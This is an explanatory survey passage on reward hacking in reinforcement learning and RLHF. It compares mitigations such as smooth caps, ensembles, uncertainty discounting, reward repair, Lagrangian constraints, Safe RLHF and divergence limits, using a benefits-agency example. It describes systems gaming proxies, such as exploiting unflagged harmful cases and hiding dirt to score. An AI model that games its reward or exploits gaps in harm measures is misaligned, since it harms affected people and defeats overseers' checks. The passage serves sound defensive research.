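*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a smooth cap to avoid a sudden cut-off. The method subtracts the reward model's score for a reference response from its score for the new response, then applies the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to the difference *x*. A response that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 4 points higher earns 0.98. Another 4 points add less than 0.02. The system therefore learns quickly at first and gains little from extreme scores.

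They compared this with other treatments of the same reward, using a language model with about 2 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained model's answers against those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are adjusted for length, and 50% means no change.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
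| Subtract the running mean and divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Rescale between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Smooth cap relative to a reference response | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping may have failed because its limits moved. The ceiling rose with the running mean as the model's scores increased. Fixed ceilings did better in a separate test, where a lower ceiling reduced the proxy score and raised the win rate. A heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model had a similar effect.

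Part of the improvement may come from more stable training. The smooth cap helped algorithms that use a critic more than it helped one that doesn't. A critic predicts future reward, and very large rewards can disrupt it. The win rates came from a model judge, so they are not direct evidence of what people would prefer.

A smooth cap never changes how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. It weakens the incentive to pursue exploits that score extremely well, but an exploit that scores only 2 points above the reference still receives a reward of 0.88, the same as a real improvement of that size.

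### Combining several scores

If one score misses something, designers can add another that measures it. They usually combine the scores in a weighted average, which lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Suppose the agency scores each review out of 100 for money recovered and for how well the reviewer explained the decision. With equal weights, a review with scores of 100 and 10 averages 55 and ranks above one with 50 on both. If the agency uses the lower of the two scores instead, the balanced review ranks higher, by 50 to 10. Multiplying the scores gives the same order, 2,500 against 1,000.

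Taking the minimum prevents this trade only if at least one score falls when the system does something harmful. The scales also matter, because a strictly marked score will nearly always be the lowest and so determine the result. Neither rule helps with harm that both scores miss. A polite, clear letter may get full marks for explanation while frightening someone into repaying money they could have contested. The result is still a single number, so it loses information, which Wang and colleagues call compression.

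Extra reward components can also give the system new ways to exploit the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes this point about shaping in language models, where designers often reward several features of an answer at once. For example, a system can earn a bonus for citing sources by citing irrelevant ones, and the guarantee for potential-based bonuses does not cover this kind of bonus.

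### Ensembles and low estimates

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same job, usually from different random starting points or on different samples of data. Their estimates tend to agree where data are plentiful, but may differ where data are scarce and the models have to extrapolate. A cautious designer uses the lowest estimate, or the average minus some multiple of the spread.

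Suppose three models estimate the public value of reviews from the agency's records. For B reviews they give 58, 60 and 62. For C reviews, of which there are few, they give 130, 90 and −10. C has the higher average, 70 against 60, but its lowest estimate is −10, against 58 for B. A system that chooses by the lowest estimate will therefore pick B, but it will also avoid unfamiliar options that happen to be good.

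The method fails if the models share an error. If all three learned from records of money recovered, they would all value C reviews at about 140 and B reviews at about 100, and the lowest estimate would still favour C. Fu and colleagues cite earlier research in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation but correlated errors persisted. In their own comparison, the ensemble-based method averaged the weights of several reward models and reached a win rate of 60.7%, higher than with no treatment but lower than with the smooth cap.

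### Discounting where the reward is uncertain

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement among models with disagreement among the people who supply the rewards. The system ranks each action by

J = μ / (1 + λ(α · σₘ + β · σₕ)),

where μ is the average estimate of the action's value, σₘ is the spread of the models' estimates and σₕ is the spread of the annotators' rewards. The other symbols are weights. With λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action with an estimated value of 10 and spreads that add up to 0.25 scores 8. An action with an estimated value of 14 and spreads that add up to 1.8 scores only 5.

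The formula assumes, as Singha states, that the proxy's errors are larger where the spreads are larger. When estimates are negative, uncertainty raises the score. An action with an estimated value of −10 scores −10 if there is no disagreement and −5 if the spreads add up to 1, so the system ranks the more uncertain of two equally harmful actions higher. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive estimates.

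The main tests used grids in which a trap paid a reward of 4 but harmed the true objective, while the goal paid 10. There were ten runs of each experiment. On the smallest grid, with one trap, discounting cut trap visits from 16.2 to about 0. Leaving out parts of the method showed that measuring uncertainty without acting on it achieved little:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 16.2 |
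| Both kinds of uncertainty measured, no discounting | 13.5 |
| Discounting for annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting for models' disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounting for both | 0 |

These results are weaker than they look because the three annotators were programs, and Singha designed one of them to give highly variable rewards at the traps. The uncertainty signal therefore marked the places the system had to avoid. In a real proxy, the worst errors may be ones that every annotator makes. The true return also stayed negative, at −4.0 compared with −19.8 for the ordinary learner, so the system avoided the trap but did not do well.

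Some of the reported figures conflict. For the largest grid, one table lists 10 trap visits for the method in the last 100 episodes and another lists 274. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but the averages in the same table, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart.

Singha also tested simulated robots that hop or walk. On the walking task, standard methods reached returns of about 350, which Singha attributes to exploiting the simulator. The discounted system stayed near 110, close to the return of a separate reference policy trained to avoid jerky movement. This is consistent with steady walking, but other behaviour could earn a similar return.

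### Repairing a reward with people's comparisons

None of the methods so far adds new information about what people want. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, keep a reward model up to date by retraining it on the system's latest outputs, without new human labels. At each round, the reward model also takes the language model's internal activity as an extra input, and it trains on pairs made from the responses it scored highest and lowest. Win rates on a standard test rose by 5.2% to 8.0%. But the pairs come from the reward model's own ranking, so if an exploit has the highest score, this step treats it as the better response and reinforces the mistake.

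Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use human feedback to learn a correction *g*, which they add to the designers' proxy reward at each step. They reason that a hand-written proxy is often right about most steps, so correcting a few may take less data than learning a whole reward from scratch.

The procedure needs a reference policy, such as an existing routine, which does not have to be very good. The system first trains on the current reward. People then see pairs of complete runs, one from the newly trained system and one from the reference policy, and say which they prefer. The method fits *g* to these answers, retrains the system and repeats.

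To fit *g*, the method assumes that the chance of a person preferring one run to another is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* is the difference between the runs' total rewards. It then looks for the correction that minimises the sum of three terms:

- how badly the corrected reward predicts people's answers
- the size of the correction on pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly
- the size of the correction on the preferred run in pairs that it ranked wrongly.

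If somebody prefers a B review to a C review, the agency could raise the score for B or lower the score for C. The last term penalises changes to the preferred run's score, so the method lowers C. This suits proxies that score bad behaviour too highly, which the researchers consider the most common fault. Both penalties fade over successive rounds in case the proxy has some other fault.

In the claims example, the correction must lower C's score of 140 by more than 40 to satisfy a preference for B over C, and by more than 80 to satisfy a preference for A over C. After both comparisons, the scores rank the three kinds of review correctly, but some mixtures of reviews could still be ranked wrongly, as the earlier result on hackable proxies showed.

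Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. The first applies to a variant that sometimes picks other pairs of policies to explore. Its total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. This result requires the true value of a run to be a weighted sum of known features, and the experiments did not use this variant. The second applies to a version without that exploration. If the system's policy stops changing, which the result does not guarantee, it is at least as good as the reference policy on the true objective. This result requires, among other things, error-free preferences and comparisons of every possible pair of runs from the two policies.

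The experiments used the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations from Pan and colleagues' study of flawed rewards, plus a small grid on which an agent waters tomatoes. In the insulin simulation, the researchers made the patient's health the true objective and the cost of treatment the proxy. Pan and colleagues had done the reverse, which is debatable. A program supplied the preferences, with some random error, and the researchers averaged the results over three runs.

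Policies trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. Within the number of comparisons tested, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and keeping the system close to the reference policy. After only two rounds of correction, it was well ahead in every environment except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. It also matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random.

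Further optimisation on the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic and epidemic simulations. In the insulin simulation, performance eventually deteriorated, so the repair had only delayed overoptimisation. People may also find the comparisons harder than a program does. One insulin run has 5,760 steps, and a person who overlooks a dangerous episode may prefer the wrong run and teach the system to repeat it.

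## Constraints kept separate from the reward

Even a repaired reward is a single number, so a large gain in one part of it can offset harm in another. A *constraint* prevents this. The designers measure the harm separately and set a limit on it that the system must stay within, even if that lowers the reward. The benefits agency could keep its reward for money recovered and add a rule that at most 2% of reviews go to C claimants.

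### The constrained problem

A *constrained Markov decision process* is the standard model of a reinforcement learner with one or more such limits added. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, take the framework from a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. Each step brings a reward *r* and one or more costs *c*ᵢ, and each cost has a budget *d*ᵢ. The problem is to

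maximise E[Σ γᵗ · *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

subject to E[Σ γᵗ · *c*ᵢ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *d*ᵢ for every *i*.

Expected cost, like expected reward, is linear in the occupancy measure. Each limit on expected cost therefore makes a flat cut through the polytope of possible policies and removes everything on one side. The best remaining policy often lies on the cut, so a constrained Markov decision process may have no deterministic best policy, although an ordinary one always has one.

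In the claims example, let a C review cost 1 and any other review cost 0. The average cost is then the share of reviews that go to C, and the budget is 0.02. B reviews recover more than A reviews, so the best policy within the limit gives 98% of reviews to B and 2% to C:

R = 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 140 = 100.8

U = 0.98 × 60 + 0.02 × (−60) = 57.6.

Without the cap, the software reviewed only C claims, for a true average of −60. Within the cap, reviewing a mix of claims scores best on the proxy, because reviewing only B recovers less (100) and reviewing only C exceeds the cap.

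### Finding the policy by adjusting a price

With three kinds of claim, anyone can find the best policy by hand. For larger problems, the usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. Write *c*(π) for the average cost of a policy and λ for the *Lagrange multiplier*, the price per unit of cost. The method works with

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (*c*(π) − *d*)

and repeats three steps:

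1. Change the policy to raise the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Run the new policy and measure its average cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is over budget and lower it if the cost is under budget, in proportion to the gap, but never below zero.

In the claims example, the correct multiplier is 40. A C review recovers 40 more than a B review, so this multiplier makes the two equal in value and the software gains nothing by exceeding the limit. The multiplier also measures how much the limit reduces the reward. Raising the cap by one percentage point would add 0.4 to the average recovery but lower the true average by 1.2.

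That value of λ is harder to reach than to state. Suppose that in every round the software adopts the best policy for the current λ, and λ then changes by 30 times the gap between the measured share of C reviews and 2%. If λ starts at zero, training goes as follows.

| Rounds | Multiplier | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0, then 29.4 | All C |
| 3–34 | Falls from 58.8 to 40.2 | All B |
| 35 | 39.6 | All C |
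| 36–84 | Falls from 69.0 to 40.2 | All B |
| 85 | 39.6 | All C |

From round 35 on, the pattern repeats every 50 rounds, with one round of C reviews and 49 of B reviews. The share of C reviews over a full cycle is 2%, but no single round has that share. An agency that stopped training after round 35 would deploy a policy that reviews only C claims.

Practical algorithms change the policy gradually, which makes the swings smaller but does not remove their cause, which is that λ rises only after the system has broken the limit. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the standard guarantees for this method cover the average of the policies and multipliers over training, not the final ones. In their experiments, early estimates of future reward were so inaccurate that the algorithm could treat a broken constraint as satisfied. Momentum, a common way to smooth updates, also kept multipliers high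 for too long after the system had come back within its limits. The researchers reduced the momentum, replaced the estimates with rewards from actual runs and kept each multiplier within a fixed range.

Some limits can't all be met at once. If the agency capped C reviews at 2% and also required an average recovery of 110, no policy would comply, because the cap allows an average of at most 100.8. The multipliers would then keep rising unless the designers bounded them.

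### Why a penalty is not a cap

No fixed penalty per C review reliably produces the capped policy, although fixing the penalty would be simpler. A penalty of 39 leaves C a net reward of 101, above B's 100, so the software still gives every review to C. A penalty of 41 leaves C with 99, and it gets no reviews. At exactly 40, every mixture of B and C gives the same net reward, so the reward does not favour 2% over any other share.

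Giving C no reviews is better for the public here, at 60 against 57.6, but only because C reviews do nothing except harm. If the agency needed a few of them, for instance to find people it had underpaid, a penalty of 41 would end those too. The penalty needed also depends on amounts that change. If the average recovery from a C review rose from 140 to 150, a penalty of 41 would no longer be enough and every review would go to C. The cap would still hold, and the multiplier would rise to 50.

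*Position* (2025), which urges machine-learning researchers to use constraints rather than fixed penalties, has a similar example with a single number to choose. When the penalty coefficient is below 1, the limit has no effect on the solution. When the coefficient is above 1, the solution stays far inside the limit and performs much worse on the main objective. The paper also objects that coefficients take a lot of effort to tune and that they turn a firm requirement into something the system can trade away.

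One kind of fixed penalty does work in the claims example. Suppose the agency deducts nothing for C reviews up to 2% of the total and deducts 50 for each one beyond that. The software gains 40 from each C review within the allowance and loses 10 from each one beyond it, so it stops at 2%. Any deduction above 40 gives the same result, so the exact figure matters much less. But the deduction depends on the overall share of C reviews, so the agency can't build it into the score of a single review. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also argues for a fixed penalty instead of the adjusted multiplier that language-model developers had used.

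### On average, with high probability or at every step

A limit on an average can be met even when some batches exceed it by chance. If each review has a 2% chance of going to a C claimant, about a third of all batches of 100 reviews will include more than two C claimants. Whether that matters depends on the harm, so an agency might accept it for an inconvenience but not for an eviction.

*Constrained policy optimisation*, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep average cost within its limit throughout training. Each update selects the policy with the highest predicted reward from those that are close to the current policy and predicted to comply. According to Osei, every update comes with a guarantee. The guarantee concerns expected cost, and in practice the predictions rely on samples of behaviour, so prediction errors can lead to violations.

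*Projection* makes an ordinary update and then moves the result to the nearest policy in an allowed set. If an update took the agency's shares to 50% B and 50% C, the nearest policy within the cap would be 24% A, 74% B and 2% C. Some reviews go to A because projection depends only on distance, not reward, and later updates would shift them to B. The limit holds after every update if the designers can calculate compliance from the policy itself. They can do this for shares of reviews but not for, say, the number of claimants who fall into debt.

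A *hard action filter*, or shield, checks each action just before the system takes it. The agency's filter could block further C reviews in a batch of 100 once it contained two. The limit then holds in every batch, whatever the policy has learned. But the filter has to recognise a C claim in advance, and a simple filter does not detect harm that builds up over many steps that each look harmless.

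Other designs require the system to do nearly as well as a known baseline while it learns. For example, a bandit might have to keep its total reward above 90% of what the base policy would have earned, with high probability at every moment. It tries something new only when the worst outcome would still leave its total above this floor. The agency's base policy recovers 76.8 per review, so each ordinary review leaves a surplus of 7.68 over the floor. A trial that recovers nothing falls 69.12 short, so the software must build up the surplus from nine ordinary reviews before each early trial. This protects the agency from costly experiments, but the floor is set in money recovered, so a policy that reviews only C claims easily passes by recovering 140.

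High confidence can also apply to the finished policy. Suppose the agency wants to be 95% sure that the share of C reviews is within 2%. A simple test would check 149 random reviews by the new policy and approve it only if none is a C review, since a policy at the limit would pass about 5% of the time. However, a policy with a 1% share would pass only about 22% of the time. Reaching this confidence therefore requires either more checks or a policy well below the limit.

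| Method | When the limit holds |
|---|---|
| Lagrangian method | On average over training; individual policies may break it |
| Constrained policy optimisation | On average, after every update, as far as the predictions are accurate |
| Projection | After every update, for limits that designers can calculate from the policy |
| Hard action filter | At every step, for actions that the filter recognises |
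| Bandit with a baseline | At every moment with high probability, for the running total |
| Test before release | With a chosen probability, for the finished policy's average |

### When the record misses half the cases

All of these methods act on a measured cost. Suppose the agency identifies C claimants from a record of vulnerability that misses half of them. If the software ignored the record when choosing among C claims, a recorded share of 2% would mean a real share of 4%. The true average would fall from 57.6 to 55.2, which is a small loss given the size of the error.

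The software does not choose that way, because a C claim without a flag recovers 140 and does not count towards the limit. If there are enough unflagged C claims, the best policy gives them 98% of reviews and gives flagged C claims the other 2%. The record shows perfect compliance, but the average recovery is 140 and the true average is −60, the same as with no limit. If unflagged C claims could fill only 30% of reviews, C would get 32% in all and the true average would be 21.6. A projection or an action filter that used the same record would allow all of this.

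The constraint has become a second proxy, and optimisation finds errors in it the same way it finds errors in the reward. The one warning sign would be the multiplier falling from 40 to 0, because with plenty of unflagged claims available, the limit no longer reduces the reward the software can achieve. A multiplier of zero on a limit that should reduce the reward substantially is a good reason to investigate, and a careful check of a few dozen reviews the software had chosen would show that nearly all were C claims.

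### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought constraints into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. For example, a complete answer to a question about committing murder is helpful in a narrow sense but harmful. Crowdworkers therefore judged the two qualities separately. They first marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

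The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model and the harmlessness rankings trained a cost model. The safe and unsafe labels also trained the cost model, so it tended to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. The researchers first wanted to require a cost of zero or less for every possible answer, but they considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They limited the average cost instead, with a margin that developers can adjust. An average limit can be met even when some answers are harmful. For example, if nine answers each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero.

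Dai and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for three rounds, adjusting the multiplier as they went. On their evaluation questions, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also found the answers more helpful. These gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round brought new labelled data and the later rounds added questions that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. They also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjusted multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

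The cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only 84.54% and 85.88% in the next two. A system optimised strongly enough could search for the harmful answers that such a model misses, as the agency's software did with unflagged claims.

Later research has mostly tried to strengthen the limit, though the methods described here all still need a measure of harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each question-answer pair, so harmless answers can't offset a harmful one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via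 Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation.

### Limiting the proxy reward itself

Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints for a different purpose, to stop a system from raising a reward past the score where it stops being a good guide. They called the score at which this overoptimisation begins the *proxy point*.

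The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. An average of other measures of text quality and variety served as the true objective. To find the proxy points, they trained models on one reward at a time, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, and recorded the true score during training. The true score rose and then fell with both rewards.

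The two rewards were correlated, so raising one also changed the other. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to the true score as a function of both rewards and took its highest point. This point differed from the pair of peaks found for each reward separately, and worked better as a target.

The most successful version trained the model to stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while each reward hit its proxy point exactly. Its multipliers could be negative, which pushes a reward back down if it exceeds its proxy point. This version had the highest true score at the end of training and maintained its score better than fixed weights did when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% lower made the true score level off at a lower value, and setting them 10% higher led to overoptimisation.

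The claims example shows that reaching the right proxy score is not enough by itself. The agency's best-of-*n* software did best for the public at *n* = 4, with a proxy average of 97.9 and a true average of 45.5. A policy that divides its reviews between A and C, with about 47% going to C, has the same proxy average but a true average of about −18. The best proxy score to aim for therefore depends on the optimisation method, and much of the benefit comes from requiring the policy to stay close to the original model.

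Moskovitz and colleagues also let a search procedure adjust the targets during a single training run, which saved much computation. Every version needed some access to the true score, and the tests used only one small model and two rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the approach to a learned reward model, but it used a gold model to find the proxy point and so needed the same kind of access.

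### Stating limits as rates of behaviour

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., February 2026) adapts the Lagrangian method to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then reinforces the outputs with above-average rewards. It needs no separate model to predict future reward.

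Each cost is 1 if a run breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the limit is an easy-to-understand rate, such as a violation in at most 1% of runs. Girgis and colleagues standardise the reward and each cost separately, and only then combine them using the multipliers as weights. Combining them first and then dividing the total by its standard deviation would distort the weights. Suppose the reward has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 10 within the group, while the cost has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their influences on the total are 2 and 0.08, so the constraint has 80% of the weight but hardly any effect. Changing one multiplier would also change the shared divisor, and therefore the effect of every other term.

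In a small grid with lava to avoid and a battery to keep charged, training was steadier with the corrected method, and violations settled near the permitted 1%. The uncorrected version reduced violations almost to zero early on and kept them there, although its multipliers were small.

A more demanding test used a driving simulator based on real scenes. The researchers set a target of 99% for each of three rules and rewarded progress and comfort. The table gives results on difficult test scenes.

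| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Equal fixed weights | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision at fault | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.7% |
| Stays on the drivable area | 78.9% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Drives in the right direction | 97.8% | 90.0% | 98.9% |
| Progress (0 to 1) | 0.836 | 0.954 | 0.796 |
| Overall score (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.490 | 0.774 |

With equal weights, the system made more progress by breaking rules more often. Weights tuned to its known faults raised the overall score to 0.623, still below the starting model. Constraints did much better, but the system missed all three targets. On artificial scenes that tested recovery from mistakes, compliance was only 85.3%, 83.0% and 89.7%. An older Lagrangian method scored slightly higher overall on those scenes. Compliance during training therefore does not guarantee compliance in new situations.

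The third test, on school mathematics problems, reversed the usual roles by rewarding short answers and treating correctness and formatting as constraints. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a method without these constraints averaged 127 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer and got 76.8% right. The constrained version averaged 257 tokens and got 88.7% right. Such problems suit this approach unusually well because their answers are easy to check.

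### Two small experiments from 2026

In October 2026, Osei tested a fixed penalty on the robot that hid dirt under a rug. The robot incurred one unit of cost each time it covered dirt and one if it ended a run still carrying some, and each unit reduced its reward by 2. After training, the robot no longer covered any dirt, and it delivered two of the four pieces instead of none.

Besides the penalty, the new robot had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of training data came from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the original robot. The penalty discouraged cheating, but the robot apparently also needed examples of how to clean.

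The paper's more interesting result is that, in this environment, the robot's gain in proxy reward always equals its true reward plus its cost. For the trained robot, the proxy gain was 3, the true reward 2 and the cost 1. Since the robot covered nothing, the unit of cost must be a piece of dirt that it picked up and never delivered, although according to the paper the final policy had stopped doing this. If a filter capped the cost at K units, the true reward in any run would be at most K below the proxy gain. Osei proved this bound but didn't train a robot with such a filter.

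The claims example has an identity of the same kind. For every policy, the true average equals the proxy average minus 40, minus 160 times the share of C reviews. Capping that share at 2% means the true average can be at most 43.2 below the proxy average. At the cap, a proxy average of 100.8 gives a true average of 57.6. The bound relies on a complete count of C reviews, so it fails if the record misses any.

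*Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, March 2026) tested projection on a system that learns which of seven AI agents should handle a financial task. The authors, who work at the bank Grupo Santander, were concerned that repeated success would lead the system to rely on a single agent. Rules that the learning process couldn't change set a minimum amount of exploration and a maximum share for any agent. After every update, the system moved its settings back within those rules.

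At the faster of two learning rates, the probability of choosing the favourite agent after 250 steps was as follows.

| Task | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 1.000 | 0.942 |
| Monitoring of payments | 0.985 | 0.950 |
| Analysis of business reviews | 0.442 | 0.442 |

Projection enforced the limits reliably, with almost no loss of reward. But an agent that gets 94% or 95% of the work is still dominant, and in the last task the limits made no difference. How much variety remained depended on where people had set the limits. The rewards were also artificial and came from a perfect evaluator. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz acknowledge that a biased evaluator could concentrate work on agents it wrongly rated highly.

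### Does a constraint only move the problem?

A sceptic can say that constraints don't remove the original difficulty, because designers who couldn't write down the true objective must now list the harms, find a measure for each and set a limit. Any harm missing from the list is left unconstrained, and optimisation can exploit any gap in a measure. A cost model also loses information in the way Wang and colleagues describe for reward models.

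The usual reply is that a limit can be easier to state than a trade-off. To set the right penalty, the agency would have to know how much more a C review recovers than a B review, and update the figure whenever recoveries changed. The agency can decide that at most 2% of reviews should go to vulnerable people without knowing that difference. Some limits, such as legal duties, come from outside. Dai and colleagues found modest evidence that people judge separate qualities more consistently than overall preference. Their crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time about helpfulness and 66.53% about safety, but 61.65% when giving one overall preference.

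This reply is right that prices are hard to set, but it leaves out that levels are hard to set too. Somebody has to choose 2% over 1% or 5%, and that choice involves a trade-off even if nobody writes it down. The multiplier shows part of that trade-off. A multiplier of 40 means the agency gives up 40 in recovered money each time the cap replaces a C review with a B review. The public gains 120 from the same change, so a cap of zero would have been even better. The agency can't observe the 120, but it can ask its managers or the claimants whether avoiding one C review is worth 40.

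The objection is strongest when the reward and the cost depend on the same flawed information. If the software can identify which vulnerable people are missing from the record, a cap based on that record gives little protection. The objection is weaker when the harm is well known and the people who measure it use evidence that the system can't influence or predict. A constraint requires an accurate count of the one thing it limits, but it doesn't require a complete account of what the public wants.

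## Limits on how far a system may move from known behaviour

A cap on C reviews works only if somebody already knows that C reviews do harm. To guard against harms that nobody has identified, designers can limit how far the system moves from its base policy. A base policy that has run for years gives some evidence about its harms, even if nobody has listed them. The proxy was also probably a fair guide to the behaviour that people saw when they chose it.

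### A price on divergence

The most common method subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base policy. With a price of β per nat, the system maximises

Σ π(*a*) · *r*(*a*) − β · D(π ‖ π₀).

The solution is

π\*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) · exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the shares add up to one. To see why, take logarithms of the solution and rearrange it as *r*(*a*) = β · ln Z + β · ln(π\*(*a*)/π₀(*a*)). Putting this into the objective turns it into

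β · ln Z − β · D(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so no other policy scores as high.

In the claims example with β = 50, the weights are 0.60 × e^1.2 = 1.99 for A, 0.38 × e^2 = 2.81 for B and 0.02 × e^2.8 = 0.33 for C. Dividing each weight by their total gives shares of 39%, 55% and 6%. A lower β lets the policy move further.

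| β | Share of reviews going to C | Divergence (nats) | Proxy average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2% | 0 | 76.8 | 33.6 |
| 50 | 6% | 0.11 | 87.0 | 36.8 |
| 20 | 24% | 0.71 | 104.4 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 74% | 2.52 | 129.2 | −28.7 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 3.91 | 140 | −60 |

No value of β scores above about 36.8, and any value below about 27 leaves the public worse off than the base policy does. Best-of-*n* reached 45.5 with the same proxy. The results differ because the exponential depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. At β = 20, C's share is twelve times its base share, whereas picking the best of four claims can't make any kind more than four times as common.

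A limit on the KL divergence D provides some protection. If the proxy's error varies by at most M across all actions, Wahi shows that the average error can change by at most M · √(D/2) from its level under the base policy. The agency's proxy overstates public value by 40 for A and B and by 200 for C, so M is 160. At β = 20, the average error rises by 36, compared with the bound of 96. The bound is too loose to guarantee the agency an improvement at any β, because the proxy's errors vary by more than its scores do.

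Distance from the base policy is also a poor indicator of the direction in which a policy has moved. In Wahi's three-output example, the base policy is uniform and the evaluator overrates only the second output. A policy 0.28 nats away that favours the first output is exposed to less error than the base policy, while one only 0.013 nats away that favours the second output is exposed to more.

### Defining a proxy by its base policy

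*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on how designers choose one. A designer who picks average speed as a proxy for good traffic flow is imagining ordinary drivers, for whom higher speeds do mean shorter journeys. The paper therefore calls a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

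The agency's proxy qualifies because its correlation under the base policy is 0.50. Reviewing only C claims counts as hacking because its true average of −60 is below the base policy's 33.6. This definition is much easier to satisfy than Skalse and colleagues' unhackability, since the proxy may be very wrong about behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. It also excludes some overoptimisation. For example, best-of-*n* at *n* = 10 is past the peak but does not count as hacking, because its true average of 37.8 is still above the base policy's.

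The definition leads to a lower bound on true improvement. Write ρ for the correlation, σ_R and σ_U for the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and μ and μ₀ for the occupancy measures of the new and base policies. Then

(U(π) − U(π₀)) / σ_U ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (R(π) − R(π₀)) / σ_R − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²(μ ‖ μ₀)) ].

The left side is the gain in true reward, in standard deviations. The first term in the square brackets is the gain in proxy reward on the same kind of scale, which the designers can measure. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. It depends on 1 − ρ², the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not explain, and on the *chi-squared divergence*,

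χ²(μ ‖ μ₀) = Σ μ(*s*, *a*)² / μ₀(*s*, *a*) − 1.

The proof standardises both rewards and subtracts ρ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the misleading part of the proxy, which has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − ρ² under the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far this mean can rise when the policy changes, and that limit is the penalty term.

A weaker correlation increases both the factor 1/ρ and the penalty, and the net effect is to lower the maximum value of the bound. For any policy, the bound is at most 0.63 times √χ² when ρ is 0.9 and 0.27 times √χ² when ρ is 0.5. It also requires that the new policy does nothing the base policy never did.

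For the agency, σ_R is 21.3 and σ_U is 23.5. Reviewing only C claims has a chi-squared divergence of 49, and the bound warns that the true average could fall as low as −110. Reviewing only B claims, the best policy for the public, could lower it by 0.7 as far as the bound can tell, although it actually raises it by 26.4. The policy with the highest bound gives about 90% of reviews to B and 10% to C. Its guaranteed true average is 41.7 and its actual one is 47.6. The agency can find this policy by maximising

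R(π) − λ · √χ²(μ ‖ μ₀), with λ = σ_R · √(1 − ρ²),

which here makes λ about 18.4.

### Penalising where a policy leads

Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence between action distributions, which are the probabilities of the available actions in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing both the KL divergence and the action distributions it compares.

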